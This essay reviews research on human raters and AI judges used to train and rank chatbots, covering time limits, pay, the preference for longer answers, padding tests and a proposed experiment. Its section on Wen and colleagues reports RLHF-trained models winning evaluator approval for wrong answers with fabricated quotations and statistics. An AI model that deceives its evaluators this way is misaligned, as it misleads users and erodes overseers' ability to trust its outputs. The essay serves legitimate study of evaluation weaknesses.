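Rating times vary widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets, taking a median of 48 seconds per judgement in one and 47 in the other. These times exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may leave out some silent reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

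*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds for a pair of stories of about 500 words each. Reading both stories at 240 words a minute would take about 250 seconds, so the fastest rater, who also had to score the stories on six dimensions, either skimmed or read more than twice that fast. The researchers saw no sign of erratic rushing because each rater's pace was consistent, but a consistent pace doesn't rule out skimming.

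Some employers limit the time raters have for each task. One of Google's raters told the *Guardian* that her limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each (casilli.fr, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Fifteen minutes is enough time to read two such answers but not to check every claim in them. Workers who rated Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

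Pay varies even more. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts pay for Google's American raters at $16 to $21 an hour. The median was $15 in a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those with a time allowance thought it was often too short to do a task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, and the survey covered other kinds of data work too, so its figures may not be typical of raters. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed work in law, medicine and finance at $24 to $300 an hour.

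Much of the better-paid work is not hurried. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes people hired through the company Mercor who spend hours on each task, writing model answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Google told the *Guardian* that its raters' scores help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The most rushed ratings may therefore not be the ones that train the leading models.

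Like the uninvolved students in the 1984 study, paid raters have little personal stake in what they read, since they will rarely use the answer themselves. But they may lose work if a supervisor finds their ratings careless, so they have a reason to read closely, or at least to choose answers that are easy to defend. If length also impresses supervisors, a long answer may be the safer choice.

Visitors to rating websites ask their own questions, so they may care about the answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which choosing between answers has a small practical consequence, because the conversation continues from the chosen one. Its users are well educated (89% have a college degree), but someone who asks a question often doesn't know enough to judge the answer.

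Many raters therefore seem to be limited more by low ability than by low involvement. They may want to choose well but lack the time or knowledge. The elaboration likelihood model predicts more reliance on cues in either case, but the remedies differ. Paying raters more for correct judgements will not help much if they have three minutes to assess an unfamiliar medical claim.

Many raters may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form an opinion on the spot from the context. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts concerned harm, not length, but raters with no firm opinion seem likely to treat more points as better.

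Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger, although speed also depends on the person and the difficulty of the text. A fast choice is therefore not necessarily careless, and researchers would have to set the time limit themselves to find out whether hurry makes raters rely on cues.

### Longer answers win more votes

Analysts of Chatbot Arena estimate the influence of length with a model of this form:

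P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ·Δlength)

P is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's. θA and θB are the models' strengths, estimated from all their contests. Δlength is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the advantage from each extra unit of length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability. If the models are equally strong and their answers equally long, the total is zero and P is 50%.

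In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated this model with several formatting features added. They measured the difference in length relative to the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more in an answer of 40 tokens than in one of 520. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

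In an April 2025 update, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers and 0.020 for lists. More lists therefore brought little advantage beyond the length they added. But the analysis counted each list once, however many points it contained.

Scale AI reported a similar pattern in September 2025. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, far more than the difference between most pairs of answers. If we assume the models are equally strong, ignore ties and treat the effect as proportional to the difference in length, then γ is ln(67/20)/2,000, or about 0.0006 per token. An answer 500 tokens longer than its rival would then win about 57% of the time.

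Other recent data also suggest a modest effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled a test set of Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than its rival and had at least as much formatting. Because the test set includes only such votes, it doesn't show how common they are.

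### Why γ cannot identify a cue

A positive γ could mean that voters are impressed by length, or that longer answers tend to contain more of what voters need. Suppose voters respond to both length and useful points, but the analyst measures only length. The estimate will then be roughly:

γ = c + a·k

Here c is the effect of length itself, a is the value voters place on each useful point, and k is how many more useful points an answer typically contains for each additional unit of length, say 100 words. If voters go entirely by length, c might be 0.2 and a would be zero. If they care only about content, c would be zero, but a might be 0.4 and k might be 0.5, which means one more useful point for every 200 extra words. In both cases γ is 0.2, so the two groups would vote for the longer answer equally often.

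More votes would make the estimate of γ more precise but would not solve this problem. Replacing length with the number of points would not help either, because answers with more points also tend to contain more useful ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They propose randomised trials as the next step. If researchers added words but no useful points, k would be zero, and γ would stay at 0.2 for the first group of voters and fall to zero for the second.

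*Reward Bias Substitution* reports indirect evidence that length is more than a cue. Two methods of removing length's influence from reward models made the models worse at predicting people's choices, and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Length therefore helps predict what people choose. But the test treats those choices as correct, so it cannot show whether the longer answers were better.

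Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show in *Worth the Wait?* how far votes can depend on something other than content. They analysed compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer when a question was repeated. Stored answers appeared almost at once, while new ones appeared gradually as the model wrote them.

The site had decisive votes on both the gradual and the sudden version of 265 texts. The same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call the sudden version complete and 12 percentage points more likely to call it superficial. The words were identical, so the number of points in the text can't explain these differences.

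This matters for studies of length because a voter who calls a longer answer "more complete" has not necessarily assessed its content. Sudden delivery may also affect votes partly because people skim a block of text that appears all at once. The study is less informative about difficult questions because many of the repeated prompts were simple, such as asking for the capital of France.

### Three minutes to find a mistake

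Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a time limit and questions with known answers. In one task, 35 people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, read an AI's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

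The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take over 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The evaluators could therefore consult only part of each passage, so their ability to check the arguments was low. But their motivation was fairly high, because a correct judgement on the reading task paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

The researchers compared each model's answers before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they replaced the reward model with an automatic check that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged answers overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer as right.

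| Task and source of reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly any more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time in a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540).

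Length was not the only reason the trained model's arguments were more persuasive. The model also invented or selectively quoted evidence, contradicted itself less often and made subtler errors of reasoning. It once supported a wrong answer with fabricated quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." That evaluator had looked at the content and accepted it, rather than just counting points.

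Wen and colleagues also did not test whether hurry caused the mistakes, because everyone who did a given task had the same time limit. Hurried ratings do not seem necessary to produce misleading answers, since the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 24 percentage points even when the evaluations of similar arguments came from people with no time limit. The increase was almost exactly the same with Arena votes. When the researchers trained models to be correct instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

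The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and are now old, so the size of the effect may not hold for current chatbots. Later work has focused more on reward models than on people under time pressure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where researchers can make an answer longer without changing whether it is correct. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordier answers, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised them. A chatbot trained with one of those newer models might learn to leave out useful explanations.

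### Padded lists and AI judges

Developers also use AI models as judges, which are cheaper than people and don't work under time pressure. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) adjusted one such evaluation, AlpacaEval, for the length of answers. AlpacaEval's creators had originally made no such adjustment because people showed similar biases.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, devised a test that comes close to isolating the effect of the number of points. They had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 answers, then put each rephrased list in front of the original list, which doubled the number of items without adding any information. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer.

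All three judges tested were susceptible, though GPT-4 was much less so than GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, but they didn't always recognise the same points in different words. The test changes length along with the number of items, so it can't show which misled the judges.

More recent results depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a score that is positive when a judge prefers padded answers. The score ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 for three models (Pro, Flash and Llama), but was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude, which slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, every judge chose the longer, complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore appeared to distinguish padding from useful content, while the other three tended to choose the longer answer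 in both situations. GPT-4o was already old by then, and these scores may not describe the newest judges.

The instructions also affect how much padding sways a judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one answer with fluent but redundant text and tested five openly available models as judges. An index of how far their verdicts followed the padding ranged from 0.35 to 0.70 with the ordinary procedure and from 0 to 0.18 with the most resistant one. The bias also appears with spoken answers. In pairs that people had rated as ties, every model tested in *AudioJudge* (2025) preferred the longer answer.

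An AI judge's preference for padded lists doesn't tell us how a hurried person would rate them. Judges may have learned it from human preferences, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons suggest that models can also favor a feature more strongly than people do, or favor one that people don't. It would be useful to test people on the same padded lists.

### Three points or nine, in 30 seconds

No published experiment seems to vary the number of points, their quality and the time for rating together. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) comes close. Participants judged eight AI-written passages with the source material available. Some passages were sound, while others misrepresented the evidence or drew conclusions it did not support. But every passage was about 150 words long, and the researchers measured how long people took instead of limiting their time.

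A direct test could use the same kinds of flaw. Each rater would see a question and two answers, and choose the better answer. One would be a reference answer shown to every rater. The other would make either three or nine points, all sound or all flawed. Raters would have either 30 seconds or no time limit, which makes eight groups in total. If each point has 20 words, nine points take 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so raters with 30 seconds would have to skim the nine-point answer even if they ignored the reference answer.

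The table gives invented win rates against the reference answer. The first row assumes that raters with no time limit find the flaws. The other rows show three ways hurried raters might behave.

| Raters | 3 sound | 9 sound | 3 flawed | 9 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 55% | 75% | 30% | 15% |
| 30 seconds, influenced by the number of points | 45% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 30 seconds, looking for useful information | 45% | 60% | 40% | 33% |
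| 30 seconds, reading only the first few points | 45% | 45% | 40% | 40% |

The second row shows the cue pattern, in which hurried raters reward additional points even when they are flawed. The third row shows the useful-information pattern, in which hurried raters judge less accurately than raters with unlimited time, but still count additional flawed points against an answer. As in 1984, only flawed points distinguish the two patterns. Ordinary preference data are therefore little help, because most of the additional points in chatbot answers are probably reasonable.

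Hurried raters could also prefer an answer with nine flawed points because they weigh the points but miss the flaws, as the Dutch students did with weak evidence. To check, researchers could first show people each flawed point alone for about three seconds, roughly the time a hurried rater could spend on each of nine points. If people usually reject the points at that speed, but hurried raters still prefer nine to three, the preference probably isn't due to missed flaws. If people accept them, the result would be ambiguous, and the experiment would need more obvious flaws.

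To separate the effect of more points from the effect of more words, some raters would see an answer that restates three points, without new details, until it is as long as the nine-point answer. All the answers should appear on screen in the same way, because delivery alone made a difference of 28 percentage points on the French website, nearly twice the effect assumed here.

The main comparison is between answers with nine flawed points and answers with three, both judged under the time limit. If each rater makes one choice, researchers would need about 170 raters per group to detect a rise from 40% to 55% with 80% power, and about 1,530 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 45%. Even the smaller effect could matter if training amplified it.

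Researchers could also offer raters a bonus for choosing the better answer, which would raise motivation, or a short lesson on the topic, which would raise ability. If the lesson makes a difference under a 30-second limit but the bonus does not, raters are probably limited by ability rather than motivation.

Finally, the researchers could train one reward model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, then use both to score new answers. If training on hurried choices makes a reward model score answers higher just for having more points, only the first model should score an answer with nine flawed points above one with three. Wen and colleagues' result with unhurried evaluations is a reason to run this test before assuming that giving raters more time would solve the problem.
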